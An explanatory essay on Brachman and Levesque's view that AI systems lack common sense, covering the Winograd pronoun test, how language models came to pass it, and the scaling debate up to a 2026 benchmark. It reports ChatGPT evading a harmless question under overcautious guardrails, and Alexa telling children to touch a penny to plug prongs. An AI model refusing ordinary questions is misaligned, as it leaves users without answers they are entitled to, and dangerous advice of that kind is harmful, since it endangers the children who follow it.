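# Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque on whether neural networks and language models have common sense

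## What Brachman and Levesque mean by common sense

Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque are computer scientists who have worked together since the early 1980s on knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with expressing knowledge as symbols that a program can reason over. They argue that an AI system can be expert, and can sound fluent, without having common sense. They apply this argument to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted by training on examples, and to large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They made most of this argument before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Brachman, at least, has since softened his position somewhat.

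In a review of Brachman and Levesque's book *Machines Like Us*, Kautz (2023) writes that AI has had two camps since the 1940s, one working with neural networks and the other with symbols. The symbolic camp led until 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a competition in recognising objects in images. By the time of the review, most AI students learned little about knowledge representation.

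A birthday party example in Kautz's account of the book shows how the symbolic method works. A programmer writes down that a birthday party is a kind of event, that it normally falls on or near the birthday, and that Sarah had hers a month late. The program then applies rules of inference to assume the usual date for everyone else and make an exception for Sarah. In a neural network, anything learned about birthday parties is spread across the weights rather than written in as sentences by a programmer, so it is hard to locate the part about Sarah.

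Kautz writes that Brachman made his name by showing that semantic networks (diagrams of concepts joined by links) amount to a form of first-order logic. Brachman later held senior posts at Bell Labs, Yahoo and the US defence research agency DARPA. He directed the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute in New York from 2016 to 2023, according to the American Technion Society's *From Silicon Valley Smarts to Cornell Tech* (2023). Levesque, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, worked on logical methods for reasoning about beliefs and plans. In 2012 he helped to devise a test of machine understanding that requires working out what pronouns refer to.

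Levesque's 2017 book, *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, set out much of the case. According to Marshall's *Back To The Real AI*, Levesque complained in the book that since about 1990 the field had dropped its original question, how a machine could apply what it knows, for easier ones. His joint book with Brachman followed in early 2022, alongside a short conference paper that states their goal most clearly.

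### An ability, and a modest one

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to make "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" to reach "ordinary, practical goals".

Brachman and Levesque's word "ability" emphasizes what a system does with its knowledge. John McCarthy, who wrote one of AI's first papers on common sense in 1958, held that a program had it if it could deduce, unaided, a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew. A program could meet McCarthy's criterion without ever doing anything, but to meet Brachman and Levesque's it would have to act on its knowledge.

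Common sense can be "effective" without being correct every time. Brachman, in TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, said it was enough that people are "reasonably right almost all the time" as they cook dinner or walk the dog. People's common sense also has limits. The interviewer in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems* observed that subway stations still need signs telling passengers not to climb onto a live track to retrieve something they dropped.

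The knowledge is "experiential" because people gain it by living, as when they learn that a thing falls over if pushed or that a hard surface will hold something up. "Ordinary" is less precise, since what is ordinary in one place may be strange in another. Answering audience questions in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), Brachman acknowledged that there is no definitive body of common sense, though there is probably a core that most people share. Brachman added that experienced NASA engineers may well have their own common sense about spacecraft.

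Common sense also serves ordinary goals, which makes it narrower than rationality. As Kautz explains the book's distinction, common sense has an upper limit on how hard a task can be and how much reasoning it can take, and rationality does not. In the book, Brachman and Levesque call common sense a "shallow cognitive phenomenon" and say that a conclusion that takes sizable effort to reach is not common sense.

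### Between habit and analysis

Much of a normal day is routine, such as an uneventful drive to work, and takes hardly a thought. People use common sense when something odd interrupts the routine. In an August 2022 interview for TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem*, Brachman said that a person takes a quick look at the new situation, remembers something close enough from the past, adapts the memory and goes on. The person turns to slower, deeper analysis only if that fails.

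Levesque likes to illustrate common sense with a squirrel that comes up to the roadside holding a thimble. Hardly any driver has seen this or ever will, but any driver would know at once that it is harmless and rather funny, and would keep driving. Drivers would know this without having a habit to rely on or having to think about it for long.

Brachman and Levesque think common sense fits neither of the two systems of thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. System 1 is fast, intuitive and nearly automatic, as when people recognise a face. System 2 is slow and methodical, as when they solve an equation or plan a six-week trip. Common sense resembles System 1 in its speed and low effort. But it starts where the automatic routine stops, and advice or a new observation can change the outcome, as Brachman stressed in 2024, which is more like System 2. Brachman and Levesque say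 only that common sense shares features with each system and has others that neither accounts for. They feel closer to another psychologist, Kenneth Hammond, who placed common sense on a continuum between intuition and analysis and called it "quasi-rationality".

The psychological case for placing common sense between System 1 and System 2 is thin, and Brachman and Levesque remark how little psychologists have written about common sense in adults. A defender of Kahneman could reply that the squirrel example calls for a little of both systems in quick succession rather than a third system. But the placement matters for machines. Brachman noted how easily one can picture a neural network as System 1 and a logic engine as System 2. If common sense were one or the other, a better network or a better logic engine ought to supply it. If it lies between them, combining the two may still leave it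 out, and Brachman made that complaint in 2022 about existing hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods.

### Why experts can lack it

Brachman and Levesque argue that nearly all of AI's great successes, such as Go, face recognition and the diagnosis of infections, have been successes of expertise, which is skill within a bounded domain. Within that domain, expertise may be all a system needs. In the book, they say that common sense "really adds nothing to the mix" for a program that only ever deals with chessboards and only has to win. Common sense begins to matter when we think of a chess game as an event in the world. For example, a player has to know what to do if a fire alarm goes off in the playing hall, even though the alarm is not part of chess.

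A system that has only expertise tends to be brittle, meaning that it fails badly, or in ways no person would, just outside the range its makers built or trained it for. Researchers were already using the word in the 1980s to describe expert systems, programs that ran on rules engineers had drawn from interviews with human specialists. Brachman's explanation is that the specialists left out everything too obvious to mention, such as the fact that people breathe or that dropped objects fall. The programs therefore lacked these facts and could not handle cases that depended on them.

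Brachman and Levesque hold that brittleness "applies equally well" to systems trained on large amounts of data. Their evidence in 2021 consisted of mistakes by image recognisers, early GPT models and self-driving cars. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The best-known image errors, in which a network mistook a school bus for an ostrich, came from pictures that researchers had deliberately altered by amounts too small for a person to notice. These errors show that people can deliberately fool a network, but not how it handles ordinary surprises. The driving mistakes are more relevant because unexpected things happen on streets without anyone arranging them.

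### Facts without a use for them

The obvious remedy for brittle expert systems was to add the facts they seemed to lack. Doug Lenat began doing this around 1984 with Cyc, a project in which people have since written commonsense facts and rules, such as "if someone dies, they stay dead", into a knowledge base by hand. Cyc came to hold millions of these, and by 2019 it also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. Other researchers wrote formal theories of everyday physics, time and planning.

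Brachman and Levesque come from the same symbolic tradition and think the work valuable, but they judge that it never produced a system with robust common sense. They think the field mistook commonsense knowledge for common sense. When one person tells another to use a little common sense, they write, the speaker wants the other person to apply what they know to what they do, at the right moment and without being told which piece of knowledge is relevant. The speaker is not asking for a fact, since someone may know whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear and still behave foolishly.

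Brachman and Levesque call what Cyc and similar systems achieved a "fact calculator". A user enters some facts, presses a button marked "INFER", and gets a conclusion, perhaps a surprising one. In 2019 Lenat published a demonstration of this, in which Cyc drew complex inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*. Brachman and Levesque grant that the inferences used commonsense knowledge. But only Lenat had the goals and context in mind. He chose the question and decided what Cyc should do with it, and the answer had no effect on what Cyc did next.

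Brachman and Levesque are a little less critical of Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, who from the 1970s proposed that a machine should use organised memories of old situations to handle new ones. A remembered pattern can at least help the machine decide where to look next, but the approach lacks an overall design for deciding which memory to consult, when to try again and when to give up.

Lenat (2022), in *Computers versus Common Sense*, likened symbolic AI to the part of human thinking that reasons "slowly, logically, and causally". By Brachman and Levesque's account, such reasoning is too slow to count as common sense, whatever facts it uses.

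Brachman and Levesque require a system with common sense to act toward a goal, but it seems the goal can come from someone else. A plumber who advises a friend about the friend's leaking tap is using common sense. Brachman and Levesque would presumably agree, since the Penguin Random House description of their book opens with a self-driving car whose owner sends it to collect the groceries. A program that returns one answer to one question has no course of action to direct toward a goal, so it cannot show common sense as they define it, however good the answer is.

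### The charge against neural networks

Neural networks learn from examples, so they don't depend on specialists, who left obvious things out of expert systems. But Brachman said in the 2022 TechTalks interview that such systems "notice and internalize correlations or patterns" and "don't develop 'concepts.'" In the book, a conceptual structure is a collection of ideas about what kinds of things there could be and what properties they could have. A person who has one can classify something they have never seen before, such as a small animal carrying a bit of sewing kit, and act accordingly. On this view, a system that has only patterns does well when a new case resembles the old ones, but otherwise it has no other knowledge to use and no way to stop itself from doing something absurd. Brachman called the resulting mistakes unpredictable and hard to explain. He thought this was worse than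 the number of mistakes, because people can trust a colleague whose failings they know.

In the same article, the journalist makes a stronger claim, that more data and computing power do not solve the problem and merely hide it in a bigger jumble of weights. This is the journalist's summary of what "a large body of research" shows, not a statement by Brachman, although the quotation about concepts comes directly after it. Brachman and Levesque's own argument about scale, in their book, is that a system that learns only by sampling the past will miss rare but important events. Levesque had made the same point in an extract published by Nautilus as *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017).

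Brachman offered no test in the interview for whether a system has concepts. He inferred a missing mechanism from odd mistakes, and that inference could be wrong, since a system might have concepts and apply them badly. Kautz, who admires the book, also leaves room for doubt about how sharp the line is between neural networks and systems that represent knowledge. Researchers were then trying to establish when a neural network carries out, in effect, the same inferences as a graphical model, a way of representing knowledge about probabilities. Kautz wrote that if they succeeded, people could understand a network as a form of knowledge representation.

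Brachman's second complaint was that nobody could give a network a small piece of advice, such as that a certain town allows no right turns. This complaint is now weaker than his first, because anyone can type that sentence to a language model and get directions that follow it. In 2024 Brachman argued more narrowly that to take advice properly, a system must isolate the particular belief that the advice corrects, and that it was hard to see how the networks of the day would do this.

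### What would count as evidence

Brachman and Levesque define common sense by what a system can do, while the remark about concepts is about what goes on inside it. A network that reliably used everyday knowledge to get ordinary things done would have common sense by their definition, even if nobody ever found a concept in it. Brachman's later statements fit this reading. In May 2024 he said that Cyc and ChatGPT had already shown commonsense reasoning "in certain limited ways", and that it was "not inconceivable" for a purely neural system to manage all of it, though he expected the existing ones to need additions. He still found no "overall sensible behavior", in which a system combines many small retrievals of fact in pursuit of its goals.

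The evidence against the charge that AI systems lack common sense would be a system's behavior over a long period. The system would do an everyday job in a setting that nobody had simplified for it. When something went wrong that its training had not covered, it would cope quickly and tolerably well without being given the relevant fact, and it would drop a plan that had become silly. The charge would gain support if capable systems kept failing at such moments in ways no sensible person would. A single blunder proves little, because people blunder too. Correct answers to commonsense questions are also limited evidence. Levesque told TechTarget that knowing the right things and reciting them on request would not be enough; the principles have to "actually guide the behavior".

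Success in mathematics is not much evidence for or against common sense. Proving a hard theorem takes expertise in a domain with fixed rules, and it takes the kind of sustained effort that Brachman and Levesque exclude from common sense. Many sensible people cannot do algebra, and a system could prove theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove and still not know how to respond to a fire alarm.

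None of this is a test that someone could run and score. Levesque had helped propose a test in 2012, but in their 2021 paper he and Brachman still listed what a proper test would be among the questions the field had to answer.

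## A pronoun test that machines learned to pass

Levesque wanted a test of machine understanding that a program could not pass by trickery. He explained why in *On Our Best Behaviour*, a lecture he gave in 2013 when he received a research prize from IJCAI, one of AI's main conferences. One of his examples was the question of whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone has heard the question before, but people easily work out that the answer is no, because a crocodile has short legs and the hedges are high. A program could also get this right with a crude rule that anything it has no evidence for is false. But the same rule would make it answer no about a gazelle, which could probably clear the hedges.

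Levesque called rules like this cheap tricks, and argued that they can produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. Someone who hears only the answer about the crocodile cannot tell whether it came from the rule or from knowledge of legs and hedges. For Levesque, the scientific question was what the behaviour depends on. An engineer may be happy with a trick that works, but this one gives the wrong answer when the question is about gazelles.

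In Alan Turing's test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, a program passes if a judge who chats with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), objected that the program has to assume a false identity to answer questions about, say, its height or parents. They added that the winners of the Loebner competition, a version of Turing's test with five-minute conversations, relied on jokes and canned small talk. They wanted to replace the conversation with multiple-choice questions about pronouns, an idea Levesque had presented in 2011. He named the test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 work on language contained the original example.

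### How one word changes the answer

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. One schema begins "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of" and ends with either "steel" or "styrofoam". The reader has to say what "it" is.

"It" refers to the ball if the last word is "steel" and to the table if the last word is "styrofoam". To see this, the reader needs to know several things the sentence doesn't state, namely that steel is strong, that styrofoam is weak, and that one thing may crash through another either because the first is strong or because the second is weak.

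Grammar doesn't help, because both sentences have the same structure. A program that always chose the first noun would get one right and the other wrong. Contestants see only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a rule like that should score about 50% over a whole test. Counting how often words occur together should not help much either. "Styrofoam ball" is probably a more common phrase than "styrofoam table", so the counts would favor the wrong answer. In Winograd's own example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. Levesque and colleagues wrote that it was "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of those words could reveal the answer.

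They set three main rules for a good schema. Ordinary adults must find both answers obvious, ideally without noticing any ambiguity. The meanings of single words must not give away the answer, which rules out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. And the schema must be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably find the answer. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since racecars are so often associated with speed, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

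Good schemas turned out to be hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The set researchers usually report results on has only 273 sentences.

### From guessing to 90%

The only contest took place at IJCAI in 2016. Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted it, announced a $25,000 prize and two rounds. The first round used pronouns from existing texts, such as a story in which a rich old man sees that Babar the elephant is longing for a fine suit. Systems needed to score 90% to reach the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas. Six systems tried 60 first-round problems and the best scored 58%, so none qualified.

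Most entrants had written knowledge into their programs by hand, but only enough for the examples already published, and the programs did no better than chance on new ones. In 2012, Levesque and his co-authors had called the knowledge-based approach the most likely to succeed.

Language models did much better. The basic method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and check which version the model rates as more probable. According to Kocijan and colleagues, this method scored 64% on the 273 sentences in 2018, and OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71% in 2019. In May 2019 a team led by Kocijan got 72.5% by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on problems of the same kind. That November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% by fine-tuning a model called RoBERTa on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 similar problems that they had paid crowd workers to write. In 2020 GPT-3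 scored 88.3% without any fine-tuning. People scored 92% in one study of the original schemas and 86.5% in another, so the last two models did about as well as people.

### Knowledge, hints or memory

The simplest explanation is that the models learned the everyday facts from their training text. But the answers might have been in that text, or the models might have used hints in the test sentences that the writers had missed.

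Many of the answers were available. Levesque and colleagues had called the test Google-proof only on the assumption that nobody had posted the answers on the web. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts that put 58% of the original items in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and about 30% in another collection, The Pile. Still, memorization cannot explain most of the success in 2019. GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, includes Winograd schemas from a previously unreleased collection. Sakaguchi's model scored 85.6% on those, and another RoBERTa system scored 89%.

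To look for hints, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, retrained the same kind of RoBERTa model and gave it credit only when it got both sentences of a pair right. Its score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, while guessing would score 25% under this rule. The drop is less damaging than it looks. Given these scores, the model's 28 wrong answers must have fallen in 28 different pairs. In those pairs it chose the same object both times, as if the changed word made no difference, but it switched correctly in the other 108.

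Their next experiment gives more reason to doubt the models. They deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and still made the model choose between the trophy and the suitcase. No person could do this reliably without knowing the original. The model got 40% of the pairs right, well above chance. So some of the schemas contain hints, or the model memorized them, but that explains only part of the 79%.

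Elazar and colleagues also tested models that had not been fine-tuned. The best of them solved 58% of the original pairs but only 21% of the WinoGrande pairs, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that fine-tuning accounted for most of the models' success, and that no set of practice problems could be large enough to teach all of common sense. GPT-3's performance casts some doubt on this conclusion. It scored 77.7% on single WinoGrande sentences with at most a few dozen examples to show it the format, although some of the original schemas were in its training text.

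Rewording the sentences is another way to check for memorisation. Gevers and colleagues found that the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B on a sample of 100 original schemas fell from 88% to 66% when they rephrased the text. On 100 WinoGrande items whose answers had never been public, it fell only from 79% to 70%. A model that had memorised the older test would show this pattern. However, the researchers also had to change their scoring method. For the original sentences they measured the probability the model gave to the words after the candidate, and for the reworded ones they measured the probability of the candidate itself. Some of the drop may come from that change, and samples of 100 are small.

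Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, similarly found that language models do well on the standard versions of a wider range of pronoun tests but often make mistakes a person would not when the context changes slightly. Both works mostly concern models from 2024 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 would probably lose much less accuracy when the tests are reworded, though this is a guess without a published comparison.

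In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) argue that the whole dispute starts from a mistake, because working out pronouns looked like a test of common sense only to people who already held a symbolic picture of how language and knowledge fit together. Without that picture, they say, it is a test of linguistic competence, and they doubt that we can learn much about common sense from any test in language. That doubt fits Brachman and Levesque's view that common sense shows in what a system does to reach its goals. But it seems odd to call the weakness of styrofoam a matter of language. A system that reliably uses that fact to work out pronouns has some commonsense knowledge, however it acquired it, even if it cannot yet use the fact for anything else.

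### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Davis and Morgenstern, who wrote the 2022 review with three others, had helped Levesque design the test. Kocijan and colleagues, who revised the review in 2023, say the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They say it was a mistake to assume that a machine would need commonsense knowledge to work out the pronouns just because people seem to.

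This conclusion depends on separate evidence that the winning systems lacked common sense, because otherwise one could as easily conclude that they had it. The review cites nonsensical answers from language models and errors by vision systems and robots. Its most relevant evidence is that models that chose the right answer to a schema often could not pick the right explanation for it. That was true of models at the time, but current chatbots can readily explain why a styrofoam table gives way. The review also suggests replacing the test with larger tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions, but language models now do both routinely.

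AI's critics are often accused of deciding, whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, that the test never measured it. The accusation is partly fair here. In 2012 Levesque and two colleagues claimed that anything that passed the pronoun test would very probably be showing behaviour "that we would say shows thinking in people". They also considered a stronger claim, that it would be thinking "in the full-bodied sense". If statistical methods turned out to work better than hand-written knowledge, they wrote, "so be it". Ten years later, two of the three held that passing the test proved little.

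They had a reservation from the start, writing in the same paper that systems using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not conform to "the spirit of the test". This is hard to reconcile with "so be it", and it left the designers free to reject any winner whose method they disliked. However, the review admits the error and credits the people who predicted it. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find tricks for one narrow problem without addressing understanding, and he has not changed his standard since.

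Levesque made no well-known comment on the 90% result. The closest is an interview that Furbach (2019) published four months earlier, *Interview with Professor Hector Levesque, University of Toronto*. In it, Levesque was "not at all confident" that people could use the challenge to make real progress, but he gave no reason. Scores had already begun to climb by then, so the remark was not much of a prediction.

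### Whether the claim about tricks can still be tested

The models' success refutes Levesque's prediction that this test would resist statistical learning from text. Either they passed by using tricks, in which case the test was not trick-proof, or they knew about steel and styrofoam, in which case statistical learning can supply commonsense knowledge, which Levesque and his co-authors had doubted. Either explanation is consistent with the crocodile argument, that a right answer doesn't show what the answer depends on, and models that used tricks would illustrate that argument better than the crocodile example did.

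Researchers can still investigate what an answer depends on, but they have to find a case where the trick and the knowledge give different answers, as the gazelle does for the rule about missing evidence. Levesque suggested a good one in the 2013 lecture, where he replaced "styrofoam" in the schema about the ball with the made-up name XYZZY. Someone who learns that XYZZY is nearly all air can say at once that the table was made of it. A researcher can invent a new material for every trial, change its properties and see whether the answer changes with them, so memory and familiar word pairings would be little help. The evidence would be stronger if the system also used the fact for another purpose, such as advising against putting a television on an XYZZY table.

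Levesque can't easily reply, as a sceptic always could, that a system which passed all this was only using a bigger trick. He and his colleagues rejected the philosopher John Searle's argument that a system could behave exactly as if it understood a language without understanding anything. They thought it highly unlikely that a system without understanding could produce such complex behaviour and still fit inside the universe. So Levesque accepts that there is a limit to what tricks can do. The claim that a given system relies on tricks can be tested only if the person making it says beforehand how wide a range of behaviour would refute it.

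## A question ChatGPT got wrong, and the reply that larger models would fix it

Brachman's best-known example against ChatGPT is a question that contains its own answer: what gender will the first female president be? ChatGPT replied that it could not predict who she would be and so did not know her gender. Brachman told TechTarget that this was "a real goof" and that a fifth-grader would get it right. The interview is undated, but it must have taken place after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Brachman did not know whether the interviewer had tried the program yet, which suggests the first few months after the release.

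The interviewer opens the article with more alarming failures, such as Amazon's Alexa telling young children to touch a penny to the prongs of a plug in a socket. Brachman said his own example was harmless, but he worried that "you can't predict when they're going to come up with something that's shocking". If nobody can predict a program's next mistake, someone has to keep watching it. Brachman thought this mattered most where a bad decision could do physical or financial harm. He noted that many of the robots that search earthquake rubble still have a tether so that a person can see what the robot sees and steer it.

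Other people also asked ChatGPT the question. *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, a post by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, reports that ChatGPT sometimes answered correctly, sometimes answered wrongly and sometimes evaded the question. (The post leaves out the word "female", as a reader pointed out to Marcus.) Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of language models, and Davis helped to design the pronoun test. They attributed the evasion to "guardrails", a patch that OpenAI had hurriedly added to stop racist and sexist answers and that often made ChatGPT absurdly cautious.

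The reply Brachman described looks like one of those evasions. If so, it is better evidence about the program's behaviour than about whether the network had a concept of a female president, especially since the same program sometimes answered correctly. A clerk with strict orders never to guess anyone's gender would see that the order did not apply here. A program that gets such a question right on one try and wrong on the next is unpredictable in the way Brachman meant.

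### From "mimicking" to "not inconceivable"

Brachman's view of language models, which he expressed mostly in interviews, changed over two years. In May 2022, he and Levesque stated their general position in the title of *We Can't Trust AI Until It Learns Some Common Sense*. That August, three months before ChatGPT's release, Brachman told TechTalks that neural networks handling language "are just mimicking human behavior" without the concepts behind it. He was unsure how far beyond perception such learning could reach, but he said it "clearly doesn't go all the way". He also said the symbolic alternative he and Levesque proposed was a hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

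His opinion of the systems' performance had risen by the time of the ChatGPT interview, in which he called some recent ones "just incredibly impressive". He still thought their design left out things they would need in order to acquire and use common sense.

A later TechTarget article, written after the robotaxi company Cruise recalled its fleet in 2023, describes both men, in the reporter's words, as "cautiously excited" about the progress of language models. Their quotes in the article are nearly all cautious. Levesque complained that nobody understood much about where the models' answers came from, and Brachman said that nobody should release a supposedly autonomous system that lacks common sense.

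The clearest change came in May 2024, when Brachman used the words "not inconceivable" in his answers for the Institute for Experiential AI. He also said the largest neural networks gave some "pretty convincingly commonsensical answers". He still expected them to need additions, partly because they were weak at arithmetic, reasoning and planning, which older symbolic programs could handle. Arithmetic is no longer a good example of a weakness, because models now prove new theorems.

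Levesque has made no comparable concession in public, and neither man seems to have published a view on the models of 2025 or 2026.

### Why predicting text might teach common sense

The usual reply to examples like Brachman's is that a larger model will get them right. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave the fullest early statement of this idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Gwern argued that once researchers have a suitable kind of network, they can get ever more intelligent behaviour by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger networks. In Gwern's view, nobody has to build in common sense, because a network will acquire it as the easiest way to do well on a hard enough task.

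A language model predicts text, and its errors can be measured in bits per character. Pure guessing gives an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned how common each letter is has an error of about 5 bits, and one that has learned to spell has an error of 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, whole sentences start to make sense. People have an error of about 0.7 bits.

The remaining errors barely affect a model's average score, but they are obvious to a reader. Gwern imagines a model that picks "he" or "she" at random for a woman named Janelle. Always getting the pronoun right would improve its score by less than 0.02 bits per character. But once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve only by getting such things right. It has to stop predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer and keep track of which characters in a story are dead. Gwern concludes that "nothing less than true understanding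 will suffice for ideal prediction".

A model might memorise examples instead, but Gwern argues that this works only for a while. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first storing them is more efficient. But no network can store every sum on the internet, and with enough examples the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict them.

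This argument bears on two of Brachman and Levesque's. They hold that expert systems failed because specialists never mentioned what seemed too obvious. Writers leave out the obvious too, but what they write still depends on it. If someone drops a glass in a story, the story is likely to mention broken pieces next, even if no sentence says that dropped things fall. A program that predicts the story well has to pick up the connection between dropping a glass and breaking it.

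Brachman and Levesque also argue that learning from past examples will miss the long tail, the many events that are each very rare but together matter a great deal. But Gwern argues that if only real generalisation can deal with the long tail, a model that deals with it must have learned to generalise. That inference is valid, but it doesn't show that any model will deal with the long tail.

Before GPT-3, the argument had felt to Gwern "too much like a magic trick", because perfect prediction might take more text than exists, or a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern found it persuasive that GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and its average error had still fallen at roughly the forecast rate. But a lower average doesn't answer Brachman's complaint, because by Gwern's own figures, the errors that make a reader wince hardly affect it. A model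 could predict very well overall and still occasionally write something absurd.

In his 2024 answers, Brachman said that young children arguably learn general principles about the world from very large amounts of data, which they get through their senses and by handling things. So he does not deny that common sense can come from learning. The remaining disagreement is over whether text and current kinds of neural network are enough.

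### Blunders that the next model fixed

Gwern was not answering Brachman and Levesque, whose book came out two years later. The blogger Scott Alexander, who made the best-known case for scaling in June 2022, was answering Marcus. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus named others who shared his doubts, including Melanie Mitchell and Judea Pearl, but not Brachman or Levesque. Kautz did reply directly to Brachman and Levesque in his review, but he didn't argue about scale. He agreed that neural networks fail unexpectedly, and objected that Brachman and Levesque's own reasoning methods didn't account for probabilities. Still, Marcus and Brachman both infer from odd mistakes that something is missing inside the network, so Alexander's argument applies to both.

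In *My Bet*, Alexander described a cycle in which a company releases a model, a critic finds trivial tasks that it fails and says they require real intelligence, and the next model does them. To show this, he gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tested it, and the newer model got between five and seven right. He then tried six prompts that Marcus and Davis had used against the original GPT-3. In one of them, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The original GPT-3 had suggested sawing the door in half, while the newer version suggested taking the legs off the table. Alexander scored the newer version at four and a half out of six.

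He argued that no particular mistake had marked the limit of what these models could do. He did not claim that this proved Marcus wrong, since a chatbot from the 1960s could also improve a little each year without becoming intelligent.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied that the general weakness remained, although those particular errors had gone. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that had got worse. When Davis ran the full set, the improvement was smaller and some answers had got worse. His objection is strong because answers vary between runs, so some past failures would come out right on a second try even if the model had not improved. Davis also reported a new error. Asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, GPT-3 answered that a new cow would take nine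 months to be born.

In a second essay, Alexander questioned whether people have the tidy model of the world that Marcus found missing. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that the child was doing what adults do, only less well, and was not missing some part of the brain. Adults make similar mistakes when they are dreaming or not concentrating. He suspected that the brain matches patterns at deeper and deeper levels and that reasoning about the world is one of the deepest, though he put his confidence at close to 50-50.

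One child is too few to generalise from, and the comparison also favours the machine because it uses a verbal puzzle. A five-year-old who struggles with the puzzle can still find a coat, avoid a hot stove and fetch an adult when something breaks. Brachman and Levesque define common sense by practical abilities like these.

Alexander gave a 60% chance that human-level AI would need a fundamentally new approach, and Marcus gave 90%. Alexander also gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical questions of this kind, perhaps beating a ten-year-old.

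### A bet about pictures

Alexander had meanwhile made a $100 bet with a reader called Vitor, who thought image generators could not follow complicated descriptions without an internal model of the world. They agreed on five prompts. One described a stained glass scene in a library, in which a raven holding a key perches on a woman's shoulder. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced at least one picture that was right in every detail. Gwern would settle disputes.

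After three months, Alexander claimed that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Readers protested, and professional evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge judged that Imagen had succeeded on only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they judged that DALL-E 3 had succeeded on two. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five right on the first try on the final day, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern was not neutral about scaling, but Marcus also accepted the result.

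Marcus rejected the conclusion that AI had mastered building a scene from its parts. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years and could have ended up in the training data. He asked GPT-4o for a stage with, among others, a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander himself had found that GPT-4o could not quite manage a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper, and a raven holding a key. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

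Vitor's loss supports Alexander's argument, because Vitor had said in advance what pattern-matching could not do. It tells us less about common sense, because drawing a five-legged dog on request requires following instructions against habit, and many people with common sense couldn't draw one. Marcus's warning about public prompts does apply to Brachman's example. A chatbot that now correctly answers the question about the female president may have improved in general, or it may have learned from people who mocked the old answer.

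### Trick questions in 2026

A fairer test needs many questions of the same kind. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100, five in each of 20 categories, and each has an answer that sounds right but is wrong. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. In another, the internet is down, and the choice is between googling the problem and calling the provider. In March 2026, Tang gave the questions to four Claude models from Anthropic and four GPT models from OpenAI, and another language model marked the replies.

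The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, got 80.3% right. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini each got 39.7%. Questions like the one about the rental car were among the hardest, averaging 40% correct, and the two GPT-4o models got none of them right.

Tang also counted how many questions each model got right every time, which comes closer to Brachman's worry. The best model did so on 74% of questions, about 6 points below its accuracy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 58%, about 16 points below its accuracy. Tang writes that each question was run ten times, but the totals are out of 300 answers per model, which means three runs of the 100 questions. If so, the best model gave both right and wrong answers to between 10 and 19 questions. Ten runs would probably have revealed more such questions.

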